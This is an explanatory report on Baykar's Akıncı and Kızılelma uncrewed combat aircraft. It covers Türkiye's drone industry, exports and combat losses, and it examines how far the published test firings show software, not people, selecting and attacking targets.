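# Baykar's Akıncı and Kızılelma and Türkiye's push toward autonomous combat aircraft

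## Baykar, Türkiye's drone industry and what autonomy means in a combat aircraft

Akıncı and Kızılelma are uncrewed combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs), armed aircraft with no pilot on board, from the Turkish company Baykar. Akıncı is a large propeller-driven aircraft, while Kızılelma is a jet that Baykar intends to fight other aircraft as well as strike ground targets. A third Turkish UCAV, the flying-wing ANKA-3, comes from Turkish Aerospace. On 19 November 2026 Baykar announced that it had delivered three Kızılelma to the Turkish military, the first in the country's inventory, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026).

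The makers present all three aircraft as steps toward autonomous air combat. Autonomy applies to individual tasks, though, and a combat flight involves many, so an aircraft may land by itself and still depend on a person for every shot.

### The companies

Baykar is a family business founded in 1986 by Özdemir Bayraktar. His sons now run it, Selçuk as chairman and chief technology officer and Haluk as chief executive. Selçuk is also President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law. The brothers paid more income tax than anyone else in Türkiye in the latest official ranking, according to *Baykar*, an August 2026 item from the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

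Baykar and its state-backed rival, Turkish Aerospace, both depend on other Turkish suppliers. Aselsan builds radars, Roketsan makes guided munitions, and TÜBİTAK SAGE, a state research institute, develops air-to-air missiles. In *On the Road to a Fully Independent and Prosperous Türkiye*, a book chapter on Baykar's history, Haluk Bayraktar says the company works with more than 1,300 suppliers, about 750 of them active.

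Exports pay for most of Baykar's work. Baykar (2026) put its 2025 exports at $2.2 billion out of $2.5 billion in total revenue, or 88%. For the same year, Selçuk Bayraktar gave a share of approximately 90% in Hürriyet Daily News' *Kızılelma unmanned combat aircraft to enter service this year*, and the company's August statement, carried by Anadolu Ajansı, put it at "more than 90%". Baykar says it has export contracts with 37 countries, nearly all of them for the TB2, the smaller armed drone that made the company well known.

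Baykar is less dominant in Turkish arms exports than it was. Haberler's *Savunma ve havacılık sanayisi ihracatı 2025'te ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026) gives data from the Turkish exporters' assembly showing that defence and aerospace exports rose from $2.28 billion in 2020 to $10.02 billion in 2025. Baykar puts its share at a third in 2023 and a quarter in 2024, and its sales come to about 22% of the 2025 total. It ranked second among the country's defence exporters in 2025, after four years in first place.

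### Why Türkiye builds its own

Türkiye's case for making its own weapons goes back to Cyprus. According to Haluk Bayraktar, President Lyndon Johnson told Ankara in 1964 that he did not approve of an intervention there with American-supplied arms. When Türkiye did intervene, in 1974, its forces lacked communications equipment of their own and sank one of their own ships. The defence electronics company Aselsan was founded in the years that followed. Türkiye later sought armed drones from the United States and did not get them, and Baykar developed the TB2, which entered Turkish service in 2014 and carried weapons from 2015. It flew in Türkiye's 2016 operation in northern Syria, then in Libya, in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, and in Ukraine. Haluk Bayraktar, whose company sells the drones, calls them a "game-changing force" in such operations. Türkiye lost its place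 in the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because it bought the Russian S-400 air defence system, and in December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the Turkish defence procurement agency. Both events came too late to explain the TB2 but are more relevant to Kızılelma, which Baykar began to develop in 2021.

Neither dispute is over. In July 2026 President Trump said that the United States would lift the sanctions and might sell Türkiye the F-35 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Turkish defence officials replied that they also expected an end to "all overt or covert restrictions on our defense industry" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye expects US to lift all sanctions, defense officials say*). The Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections then complicated both promises (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Will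 Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?*). In early December, *Will pragmatism overcome sanctions in Turkish-American diplomacy?* (Fazla, 2026) still treated the S-400 impasse as unresolved.

### One sortie, step by step

Suppose two jet UCAVs take off to patrol airspace, find an intruder, shoot it down and return. Either a person or software can perform each step.

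| Step | A person does it | Software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | A pilot at a ground station steers the aircraft off the runway over a radio or satellite link | The flight computer runs a fixed procedure |
| Navigation | The pilot steers throughout | The computer flies a list of coordinates, or plans a route within limits that people set |
| Formation keeping | A pilot for each aircraft watches the gap and corrects it | The aircraft track one another and adjust speed and heading |
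| Detection | An operator notices something on a radar or camera display | Software picks an object out of the background and starts to track it |
| Identification | An operator judges what the object is and whether it is a lawful target | Software compares the object with known patterns and labels it |
| Decision to fire | An operator chooses the target and orders the attack | Software chooses the target and releases the weapon |
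| Missile guidance | An operator steers the missile to the target | The missile's own seeker follows the target |
| Landing | A pilot flies the approach by remote control | The flight computer runs a fixed procedure |

Take-off and landing are the easiest steps to hand over to software. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), favours the word "automatic" for them because the aircraft follows strict rules that people wrote in advance. One study it cites found fewer accidents when software handled these phases than when a remote pilot did. The TB2's first prototype made a fully automatic flight, from take-off to landing, in 2009. According to Haluk Bayraktar, some officials maintained after a demonstration that year that the landing had not been fully automatic, and the contract slipped to 2010.

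Autonomous navigation is usually basic. Most of the systems that SIPRI examined simply followed coordinates that an operator had typed in. A few newer ones, such as the American MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone, could plan a route, but people still set the speed, altitude and objective. Navigation is easier in the air because there are few obstacles and the physics is well understood. But an enemy can make it harder by jamming or falsifying the satellite positioning that many drones rely on, or by cutting the link to the ground station. Software that brings the aircraft home after a lost link is a safety feature, and having it does not show whether the aircraft could attack without the link.

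In December 2025 two Kızılelma prototypes flew in close formation using what Baykar calls smart fleet autonomy, software that lets several aircraft position themselves and fly a mission together. Baykar's *Bayraktar KIZILELMA Performs Formation Flight Using Smart Fleet Autonomy* (2025) credits the flight to an "autonomous combat pilot". The aircraft also flew an air patrol along a predefined route. Holding position beside another moving jet is a real engineering task, but it requires no judgement about whom to attack.

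When software detects and identifies objects, it starts to shape what people know. Kızılelma carries an Aselsan AESA (active electronically scanned array) radar, which steers its beam electronically and can track several targets. A radar track shows an object's presence, speed and direction, but does not establish whether it is an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner. The recognition software that SIPRI described in 2017 identified an object by checking whether its signature matched a template in a library. It worked on large, distinctive objects in clear conditions and produced more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. It could not tell whether civilians were near a target or whether an enemy had surrendered.

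SIPRI had found machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, only in experimental targeting systems. But by February 2025 Russia was using the V2U, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The V2U is a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then destroys itself on its target) that reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Learned recognition handles more variety than a library of templates, but it is harder to predict because engineers can observe its inputs and outputs yet struggle to explain the steps between them.

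### The decision to fire

Suppose an aircraft on patrol is tracking a target that its software has labelled hostile. With a human in the loop, an operator must approve each attack before the aircraft can fire a missile. With a human on the loop, the aircraft can fire without approval, but an operator watches and can stop it.

The difference is clearest when the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates or the enemy jams the link, the first aircraft holds its fire, while the second may shoot unless its designers have required a working link for firing. Armed forces have a reason to move from the first arrangement to the second, because waiting for approval takes time and depends on communications that an enemy will try to break.

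Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard when an aircraft fires a beyond-visual-range missile, because the operator cannot see the target by eye and must rely on a radar track and perhaps a label that software attached to it. SIPRI found recognition software in use mainly where targets were too distant or too fast for a person to identify and track unaided. Of the 154 systems it found with some autonomy in targeting, 50 advised a person who then decided, and another 49 could attack without a person deciding. The survey did not cover Türkiye and its figures are nine years old, but it shows that both arrangements existed well before Kızılelma flew.

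After launch, the missile's seeker takes over, and the missile follows and hits its target by itself. The United States still classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that, under the 2023 US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Examples include "fire and forget" missiles and missiles that lock on after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

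Whether the attack is autonomous therefore depends on who or what picked the intruder, not on the missile's seeker. The same missile carries out a person's choice if an operator picked the target, but completes an autonomous attack if the aircraft's software did.

The phrase "specific groups" is somewhat ambiguous. Just Security gives the example of drones launched to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one. The same problem would arise much faster with a flight of enemy aircraft that split up after a launch. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so these definitions may change.

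### Critical functions and the word "autonomous"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. In the sortie above, those functions are the decision to fire and any part of identification that determines the choice of target. Take-off, navigation, formation keeping and landing are not critical functions under this definition. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats AI for take-off, landing and navigation as not necessarily a problem, and AI that selects and attacks targets as highly controversial.

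The legal scholar Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, explains why a single label does not work for a whole aircraft. A drone that lands itself but cannot choose targets has a human in the loop for targeting and perhaps none for landing. Calling it autonomous because it lands itself would be implausible when people still control so much else. The label is more plausible for an armed drone that develops its own targets, however much of the remaining flying a person does.

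This approach does not settle how much human control over a critical function is enough, and Russia has argued that no universal standard could. The list of critical functions has also changed. In 2014 the ICRC included acquiring and tracking targets, and by that definition much of what a modern fighter radar does automatically would count.

Governments have defined autonomy in ways that classify the same aircraft differently. A Kızılelma that could fire by itself under an operator's supervision would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, which explicitly includes systems that an operator can override. It would not qualify under the definition France offered in 2016, which required a complete absence of human supervision. British doctrine from 2017 required the ability to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so an aircraft that only applied programmed firing rules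 would not qualify.

A manufacturer can therefore use "autonomous" accurately about almost any step in the table. The word most likely refers to movement, since SIPRI found autonomous functions for mobility in 277 systems and for targeting in 154. Baykar applied it to close formation flight in December 2025 and to "autonomous swarm operations and target detection" at a Turkish military exercise in October 2026. The second use covers later steps in a sortie, but not the decision to fire. In the December release, Baykar also mentioned the test in which a Kızılelma shot down a target aircraft, and named the radar and the missile but not who, or what, gave the order to shoot. Defence contractors also have a commercial incentive to use the word loosely, and Just Security observes that they often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

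An outsider with a weapon's full technical specifications would still not know everything it does, because that also depends on the user's orders. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack. Watts and Bode caution in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions* that public descriptions of autonomy in the weapons they catalogue are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that the rules under which armed forces operate these weapons are uncertain.

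Türkiye has already had one dispute of this kind, over the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces, without a data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. STM rejects that conclusion and maintains that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

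## Akıncı: the aircraft, its onboard AI and its buyers

Akıncı is the oldest of the three aircraft. It first flew in December 2019 and fired its first weapons in April 2021, according to the defence publisher Shephard. It entered Turkish service on 29 August 2021. The Turkish army received its first in April 2026, according to the defence intelligence company Janes. Türkiye does not disclose how many it has, but Shephard estimates 24.

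The aircraft has two propeller engines, a 20-metre wingspan and a maximum take-off weight of 6,000 kg. *Bayraktar AKINCI*, Baykar's product page, gives a payload of 1,500 kg, an endurance of more than 24 hours and a service ceiling of 40,000 feet, with a normal operating altitude of 30,000 feet. Shephard gives a lower payload of 1,350 kg, two-thirds of it outside the fuselage. In a June 2022 test, the aircraft climbed to 45,118 feet, which Baykar calls a Turkish record. It is slow, cruising at 150 knots (about 280 km/h) and reaching 240 knots at most.

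Akıncı flies much higher and carries much heavier weapons than the TB2, Baykar's smaller armed drone. Endurance is not its advantage, since a TB2 has stayed up for 27 hours. According to Baykar's *bayraktar tb2*, the TB2 has a ceiling of 20,000 feet and normally operates at 16,000. Akıncı can carry a cruise missile such as the SOM-A, which weighs 620 kg and has a stated range of 250 km. Janes reported one under the belly of an Akıncı at a delivery ceremony. Akıncı also has an AESA radar, equipment for intercepting signals, and weapons for use against other aircraft.

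The three versions differ mainly in their engines. Akıncı-A has two 450-horsepower engines, Akıncı-B two of 750 and Akıncı-C two of 850. Shephard lists two turboprops from Ukraine's Motor Sich, the AI-450T and the MS500, among the engines that fit the aircraft. Baykar wants a Turkish alternative, and in October 2024 Haluk Bayraktar announced a $300 million, five-year investment in engines, including a turboprop for Akıncı.

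### What Baykar claims for the onboard AI

Baykar lists "Enhanced Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" as a feature on its main product page but does not explain it. *Bayraktar Akıncı*, a page on the company's Azerbaijani site, is a little more specific and describes dual AI avionics that support signal processing, sensor fusion and situational awareness in real time. In sensor fusion, software combines readings from several instruments into one estimate, such as the aircraft's position. Situational awareness is a vaguer term that could mean anything from plotting nearby aircraft on a display to labelling them as threats.

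Other descriptions add little. The Akıncı entry in the *TURKISH DEFENCE INDUSTRY PRODUCT CATALOGUE* of SSB, the state procurement agency, dates from the development years, when the planned take-off weight was still 4.5 tonnes. SSB expected a proprietary AI system to make Akıncı "much smarter" and more aware of its operating environment. The trade site Airforce Technology describes the avionics in nearly the same words as Baykar, so its profile is not independent confirmation.

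Baykar's claims about flying are more concrete. It describes the Akıncı's taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing as autonomous, and says that take-off and landing do not depend on ground control systems. It also lists a triple-redundant autopilot, which runs three copies of the system so that one can fail safely. The TB2 has almost the same features, but Baykar calls them "fully automatic" on that aircraft. The change of adjective alone does not show that the Akıncı's system is more capable, and SIPRI's term for such functions, "automatic", fits both aircraft.

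Baykar's product page for Akıncı does not list navigation without GPS or target recognition. Baykar claims GPS-free navigation for the TB2, and Akıncı, which also has sensor fusion, may well be capable of it too. Baykar's most explicit claim about target recognition concerns a missile that Akıncı carried, Roketsan's Çakır cruise missile. In June 2025 Baykar announced an "Autonomous Target Recognition Firing Test" of the missile. Daily Sabah's *Akıncı drone undergoes autonomous firing test with Çakır missile* (2025) relays the company's account that the missile flew low, recognised its target by itself and hit it.

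Baykar attributed the "target detection" at the October 2026 exercise to its platforms as a group, not to Akıncı specifically. The table shows which step of a sortie each of these claims applies to.

| Step | What Baykar claims | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Autonomous, without help from ground systems | Baykar has filmed take-offs, but video cannot show whether a pilot was steering |
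| Navigation | Autonomous cruise | Company accounts of aircraft following a planned route home after tests |
| Formation keeping | Autonomous close formation with a Kızılelma in April 2023 | One demonstration by the company |
| Detection | AI that supports sensor fusion and situational awareness | No test that isolates what the AI contributes |
| Identification | Target recognition by the Çakır missile | One firing in June 2025, in the company's account |
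| Decision to fire | No claim on the product page | None |
| Missile guidance | Direct hits with many kinds of weapon | Videos of hits on sea and air targets |

Akıncı's ground equipment suggests that people still do much of the work in the middle of the table. The ground station has separate consoles for the pilot, the payload operator and image analysis, and customers also train pilots. Software could still propose targets to the operator, but Baykar sells Akıncı as an aircraft that a crew operates from the ground.

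### Who or what chose the target in the firing tests

On 11 September 2026 Baykar released a video of an Akıncı firing the İHA-300, a supersonic ballistic missile from Roketsan, at a target in the Black Sea more than 250 km away. Roketsan's general manager, Murat İkinci, called the launch the weapon's first live test, according to *Turkey’s Akinci UCAV Fires UAV-300 Air-Launched Ballistic Missile for the First Time* (Satam, 2026). A Turkish defence reporter whom Satam quotes puts the missile's full range above 500 km. According to Baykar's account in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bayraktar AKINCI süpersonik İHA-300 füzesi ile vurdu*, the aircraft took off from the company's test centre at Çorlu, west of Istanbul, flew to a test area off Sinop, launched the missile and returned along a planned route.

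The company did not say who or what had located the target. At 30,000 feet, an aircraft's radar horizon over the sea is nearly 400 km away, so Akıncı's own radar could in principle have found it. The position could equally have come from a boat, another aircraft or the test plan.

Janes reports that Roketsan's İHA-230, a smaller related missile, steers by inertial and satellite navigation, which means it flies to coordinates. If the İHA-300 works the same way, someone or something had to supply a position, and the missile did not need to recognise anything. The test is good evidence of range and accuracy, but not of software selecting a target.

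The Sungur test, later in September, differed because the target was flying. Sungur is a Roketsan air-defence missile, and Akıncı had never fired one at a target before. BlackSeaNews' *Випробування над Чорним морем*, a Ukrainian report based on a statement from Baykar, describes a direct hit on a high-speed target drone off Sinop. The missile had to follow a moving object, so coordinates fixed before launch would not have been enough, which places automation in the missile-guidance step. The published account leaves out who detected the drone, who identified it and who ordered the launch. Identification posed little difficulty because the test team had put the target there.

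In June 2025, Akıncı destroyed airborne targets with Kemankeş 1, which Baykar describes as an AI-based mini cruise missile, according to Baykar's *KEMANKEŞ 1 FIRED FROM BAYRAKTAR AKINCI SCORES DIRECT HITS ON AIRBORNE TARGETS* (2025). In February 2026, it used Eren, a fast loitering munition from Roketsan, against a drone that the test team had launched from the ground (Baykar's *A FIRST FOR BAYRAKTAR AKINCI* (2026)). Video of the shot included infrared footage, apparently from Eren's own seeker as it closed in, writes Binnie in *Akinci UAV shoots down aerial target with Eren missile*. Roketsan called this the first air-to-air interception by an armed drone, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the Kemankeş shots eight months earlier.

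Only one of the tests shows how the target was designated. Janes describes a video in which a laser marked a floating target before a laser-guided İHA-122, another supersonic Roketsan missile, hit it. This kind of missile goes wherever the laser points, so the person or system that aimed the laser chose the target. The video does not show whether that was a person or a system.

The Çakır test comes closest to autonomy in a critical function, since recognition is part of identification. But Roketsan says that Çakır flies through waypoints that planners set before the mission. If the planners had also chosen the target, the missile only had to find it, and the American definition would class the missile as semi-autonomous. That classification would not cover a missile that searched an area and picked among several objects, but Baykar did not claim that Çakır did this.

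### The buyers

Shephard's *Akinci*, from October 2026, counts 218 aircraft bought by countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East for a combined $6.81 billion. Both figures are uncertain. Shephard does not know the aircraft's price, so it uses take-off weight to estimate $31.25 million each. The total appears to be that price multiplied by the estimated 218 aircraft. Shephard's database entry, reviewed three weeks later, adds up to 209 exported aircraft.

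Two Gulf states account for three-quarters of those 209. Shephard estimates 99 aircraft for Saudi Arabia and 60 for the United Arab Emirates, while no other foreign buyer has more than nine. Its figures for the Emirates are inconsistent. The customer table lists all 60 as delivered, but the text has two arriving in 2024 and the other 58 following over the decade.

In September 2026, Baykar counted 16 countries that had signed for Akıncı and 36 for the TB2. Its total was 39 countries, two more than in its earlier count. At least 13 countries must therefore have signed for both aircraft. Shephard identifies 13 foreign buyers of Akıncı, three fewer than Baykar's count.

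The largest contract has been slow to produce aircraft. Saudi Arabia signed it in July 2023, and Baykar called it the biggest defence and aviation export deal in Turkish history at the time. The number of aircraft is undisclosed, but Shephard infers 99, which would cost about $3.1 billion at its modelled price. The agreement includes technology transfer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*, and reportedly some production in Saudi Arabia.

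More than three years later Shephard still had no deliveries on record, although Baykar announced on 25 September 2026 that 15 Saudi navy pilots and 15 technicians had completed their training at Çorlu. Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar'da Suudi Arabistan Deniz Kuvvetleri kursiyerleri mezun oldu* still referred to the aircraft's entry into Saudi service in the future tense. In Indonesia, which has chosen a similar route, Baykar signed a joint venture in February 2025 to assemble and maintain a reported nine Akıncıs, but none had arrived by October 2026.

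African governments have mostly bought finished aircraft. Mali's leader, General Assimi Goïta, presented the country's first Akıncıs at a ceremony in Bamako in December 2024. Two more batches had arrived by August 2026, bringing the total to eight. Mali received its whole fleet while Saudi Arabia, which had signed more than a year before the Bamako ceremony, was still training crews. Buyers that want only the aircraft can often get it sooner than those that also want factories and know-how, but not always. Shephard believes that Pakistan ordered six in early 2022 but has no record of any deliveries to it.

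Shephard attributes the export success to flexibility, price and the independence of Türkiye's supply chain. Buyers have flexibility in both the form of the deal and the choice of weapons, since Akıncı follows NATO standards for munitions and customers can fit their own. The supply chain is not entirely independent, because Akıncı has Ukrainian engine options, but its buyers depend less on Washington's approval.

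According to a Forbes analysis summarised in Hürriyet Daily News, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to Chinese armed drones after the United States declined to supply its own, then moved toward Turkish ones as relations with Ankara improved. This sequence suggests that diplomacy mattered as much as engineering in these sales.

### Combat use, losses and export conditions

The best-known Akıncı mission was the search for Iranian President Ebrahim Raisi's crashed helicopter in May 2024. Türkiye sent the aircraft at Iran's request. The mission relied on its cameras and endurance and involved no weapons.

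The combat record is less flattering, and much of it comes from the warring parties. In Sudan's civil war, the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, announced in July 2025 that they had shot down one of the army's Akıncıs. By October 2025, the outlet Military Africa was reporting a fourth Akıncı shot down. In February 2026, the New York Times verified that the group had shot down at least four of Egypt's Akıncıs.

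Shephard deducts four Akıncıs from Sudan's fleet and four from Egypt's, leaving Sudan with none and Egypt with two. Some of these aircraft may have been counted twice, because Egyptian Akıncıs were reportedly operating in Sudan from about August 2025 and it is not always possible to identify the owner from wreckage.

Other operators have also lost aircraft. An Akıncı in Libyan air force markings crashed in January 2025. Mali appears to have lost two that year, one of which Algeria shot down. In May 2026 Sudan's army claimed that it had shot down an Emirati Akıncı two months earlier. If every report is right, the total is twelve aircraft if none of the reports overlap, or eight if the Sudanese and Egyptian losses are the same four. Either number is high for fleets of this size. A large aircraft that cruises at 280 km/h is an easy target for any air defence that can reach its altitude.

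Neither wreckage nor a claimed kill shows whether a person or software chose the aircraft's own targets, so these episodes are weak evidence about autonomy. They are more useful for judging Türkiye's control over its exports. Sudan's army accuses the Emirates of backing the Rapid Support Forces. If its claim about the Emirati aircraft is correct, governments on opposing sides of one war have flown the same model of Turkish drone. In April 2026, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the Emirates had used Akıncıs to attack Iranian islands, less than two years after Türkiye had flown one to help Iran.

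The announcements disclose no Turkish conditions on how buyers may use the aircraft. Anadolu Ajansı's report on the Saudi agreement mentions training, technical support and logistics, but no limits on where or against whom Saudi Arabia may fly them. Private limits may exist, and buyers' continued dependence on Baykar for support would give Ankara some leverage to enforce them. Any such limits have not prevented sales to military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso, or a further delivery to Mali in August 2026.

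## Kızılelma and ANKA-3: the jet aircraft and the evidence of their autonomy

Kızılelma trades most of Akıncı's endurance for speed. Baykar's product page, *KIZILELMA*, lists a top speed of Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound) and a cruising speed of Mach 0.6, more than twice Akıncı's. It carries the same 1,500 kg payload as Akıncı but stays airborne for little more than three hours. Its ceiling is 40,000 feet, and it normally operates at 25,000.

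The Kızılelma's combat radius, the distance it can fly out and still return, is 500 nautical miles (926 km). The round trip takes about two and three-quarter hours at cruising speed, so an aircraft sent that far would have little time to patrol.

Baykar dates the Kızılelma project to 2021 and the first flight to 14 December 2022, but the American defence news site The War Zone traces the aircraft's development to 2013 in *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025). The stated maximum take-off weight has also risen, from an expected 6,000 kg in Jennings (2024), *Türkiye flies first production standard Kizilelma ‘loyal wingman' UCAV*, to 8,500 kg in Baykar's current figures, with the same payload.

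Kızılelma's Ukrainian engine is an Ivchenko-Progress AI-322F with an afterburner that raises thrust by about two-thirds, according to Army Recognition's *Baykar to deliver first Kizilelma unmanned fighter jet to Turkish Air Force* (2026). Baykar has long promised a supersonic version of the aircraft, but the only top speed on its product page is subsonic. The page names five versions without explaining how they differ.

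The same page lists take-off and landing on short-runway carriers as a feature, but also describes carrier operation as something Baykar is still developing. Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025) identifies the ships as TCG Anadolu, the Turkish navy's flagship, and MUGEM, an aircraft carrier under construction. The programme chronology in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026) includes neither a supersonic flight nor a landing on a ship.

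### Flying with Kaan, and with people on the ground

Türkiye wants Kızılelma to fly beside Kaan, the crewed fighter that Turkish Aerospace is developing. An aircraft in this role is often called a collaborative combat aircraft or "loyal wingman". It can carry extra missiles and sensors and fly ahead into places where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. TWZ expects Kızılelma to fly some missions with crewed fighters and others without them, but found it unclear how the crewed and uncrewed aircraft would work together.

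Kızılelma has flown beside Turkish F-16s and, in May 2026, Italian M-346 jets. Anadolu Agency calls the M-346 flight an autonomous formation flight and an important step in crewed-uncrewed operations. Teaming also involves a pilot assigning tasks to another aircraft while flying their own, which is harder than holding formation. The published accounts of these flights do not describe anyone doing this. In November 2025, The Aviationist (2025) counted only three uncrewed combat aircraft that crewed aircraft had controlled: China's GJ-11, the American XQ-58A and Australia's MQ-28.

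Kızılelma still has operators on the ground. Baykar calls every phase of its flight autonomous, as it does for Akıncı, but Army Recognition reports that two operators are involved during take-off and landing and that one is enough for the rest of the mission. The second operator is therefore involved in the phases that are easiest to automate, presumably because a mistake near the runway leaves no time to recover. Pilots train for five months and must complete 30 successful sorties.

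### The Gökdoğan shot

Kızılelma's best-known test took place off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast. Baykar dates it to 29 November 2025, while The Aviationist and TWZ put it a day earlier. The fifth prototype took off with four F-16s. A fifth F-16 and an Akıncı flew as safety aircraft. The air force commander and Selçuk Bayraktar watched from F-16 cockpits.

According to Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), the test team launched a fast, jet-powered target, which Kızılelma detected and tracked with its Murad radar. The aircraft then fired a Gökdoğan, a beyond-visual-range missile with its own radar seeker, from under its wing. The missile climbed to extend its reach, and a camera on the target recorded it coming down almost head-on. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* gives the missile's range as more than 65 km, but Baykar did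 not publish the distance of the shot.

The team had rehearsed much of this nine days earlier. Army Recognition (2025) describes a simulated attack in which the radar detected an F-16 at 48 km, tracked it steadily and passed its position and speed to a Gökdoğan missile that stayed on the wing. The two flights are good evidence that the radar, aircraft and missile work together.

They are much weaker evidence about control. TWZ raised the possibility that the accompanying F-16s had found the target and passed its position to Kızılelma, or had even been controlling the drone. Baykar contradicts the first idea, saying that Kızılelma's own radar detected the target. Aselsan adds that a secure datalink and an identification friend-or-foe system were both active. The identification system sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer. It would have helped keep the F-16s safe, but it cannot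 confirm that an aircraft is hostile.

None of these accounts states who gave the order to fire. Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile* reported that the drone "independently detected and engaged" the target, but Baykar's release makes no such claim. The release repeats the word "indigenous", and the company says every link in the chain was Turkish, but this describes the suppliers rather than the drone's autonomy.

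A person probably ordered the launch. It was the aircraft's first live air-to-air shot, with the head of the air force flying nearby, and leaving the decision to software would have been an extraordinary risk. Baykar would also have had every reason to advertise a launch decided by software. When software kept two aircraft in formation a month later, the company quickly pointed out that nobody had intervened.

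The shot could matter militarily even if a person controlled every step. The Aviationist argues that semi-autonomous drones with this kind of radar and long-range missiles can deny airspace to an enemy, although they cannot manoeuvre hard or make complex decisions. An enemy pilot who knows several are on patrol has to plan around them.

### What the "autonomous combat pilot" did

On 27 December 2025, the third and fifth Kızılelma prototypes took off one after the other from Çorlu, climbed and moved into formation. Baykar credits the formation flight to its smart fleet autonomy software and an "autonomous combat pilot". According to Turkish Minute (2025), the company said there was no human intervention "in the formation-flying portion of the test", a statement that does not cover the rest of the test.

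Errors in formation flying are dangerous at jet speeds and small separations. Baykar did not publish the separation, how long the aircraft held it, or whether they measured it with satellite positioning, a datalink, cameras or radar. The measurement method matters because aircraft that exchange satellite positions may lose formation when an enemy jams the signal, while cameras would still work in clear air.

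The pair also flew a combat air patrol, a mission in which fighters guard an area of sky and intercept whatever enters it. The patrol followed a predefined route, and Baykar mentions no intruder. The company nevertheless concluded that the test "confirmed" that its aircraft could perform air defence missions as part of an autonomous fleet. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, since a patrol with nothing to intercept tests only the flying. The same release describes interception in the future tense.

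Baykar does not define "autonomous combat pilot". Going by what the aircraft did, the term covers keeping position and following a route, perhaps with some coordination of which aircraft flies where. The account does not describe the software choosing a target, manoeuvring against an opponent or using a weapon. "Combat" seems to refer to the kind of aircraft or the software's eventual purpose.

Baykar also writes that the software lets several aircraft carry out a joint mission "under a single leader's command". Turkish Minute describes the leader as an aircraft but does not make clear whether a person would be flying it. A human leader who assigned every target would keep control of the critical functions even if software did all the flying. If the leader were another Kızılelma, human control of those functions would depend on what its software was allowed to decide.

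### Strikes on sea and ground targets

The July 2026 tests used S2, an aircraft built to the production standard. It flew from Çorlu to the air base at Merzifon on 8 July. It later took off with two JET-230 supersonic missiles and fired one at a target at sea. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026) reports a precise hit at a distance of more than 120 km. Its dateline is 13 July, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test* dates the takeoff to 11 July.

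Baykar did not disclose whether the target was moving, who or what located it, or how the missile steered. The missile's name suggests that it is related to Roketsan's İHA-230, in which case it probably flew to coordinates, as that missile does. According to the company, Selçuk Bayraktar "personally led the test", so a person was in charge, but that does not establish whether a person fired the missile.

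Later that month, S2 released two guided weapons from its internal bay, a TEBER-82 on 25 July and a TOLUN on 28 July. Baykar's *KIZILELMA SUCCESSFULLY COMPLETES FIRST FIRING TESTS FROM ITS INTERNAL WEAPONS BAY* (2026) reports direct hits with both. Weapons hanging under the wings reflect radar, so carrying them internally makes the aircraft harder to detect. Baykar had presented the Gökdoğan shot as a demonstration of "seeing without being seen", but the aircraft carried its missiles externally in that test.

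After these tests, Newdick (2026), in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*, an article for The War Zone, judged that it "remains unclear" how far Kızılelma can detect, identify, track and engage hostile aircraft independently. A modern radar detects and tracks automatically, and video shows the missile hitting its target. The uncertainty is greater for identification and the decision to attack, because Baykar has published nothing that distinguishes the software's work from an operator's.

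### Deliveries, exports and production

The three Kızılelma that Baykar delivered in November 2026 had passed acceptance tests, but the company did not publish what the tests involved. By then the programme had flown about 600 test and training sorties. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service* quotes Selçuk Bayraktar calling the aircraft a "20-year dream". The handover was late, as Baykar had promised in January to make the first delivery by the end of March.

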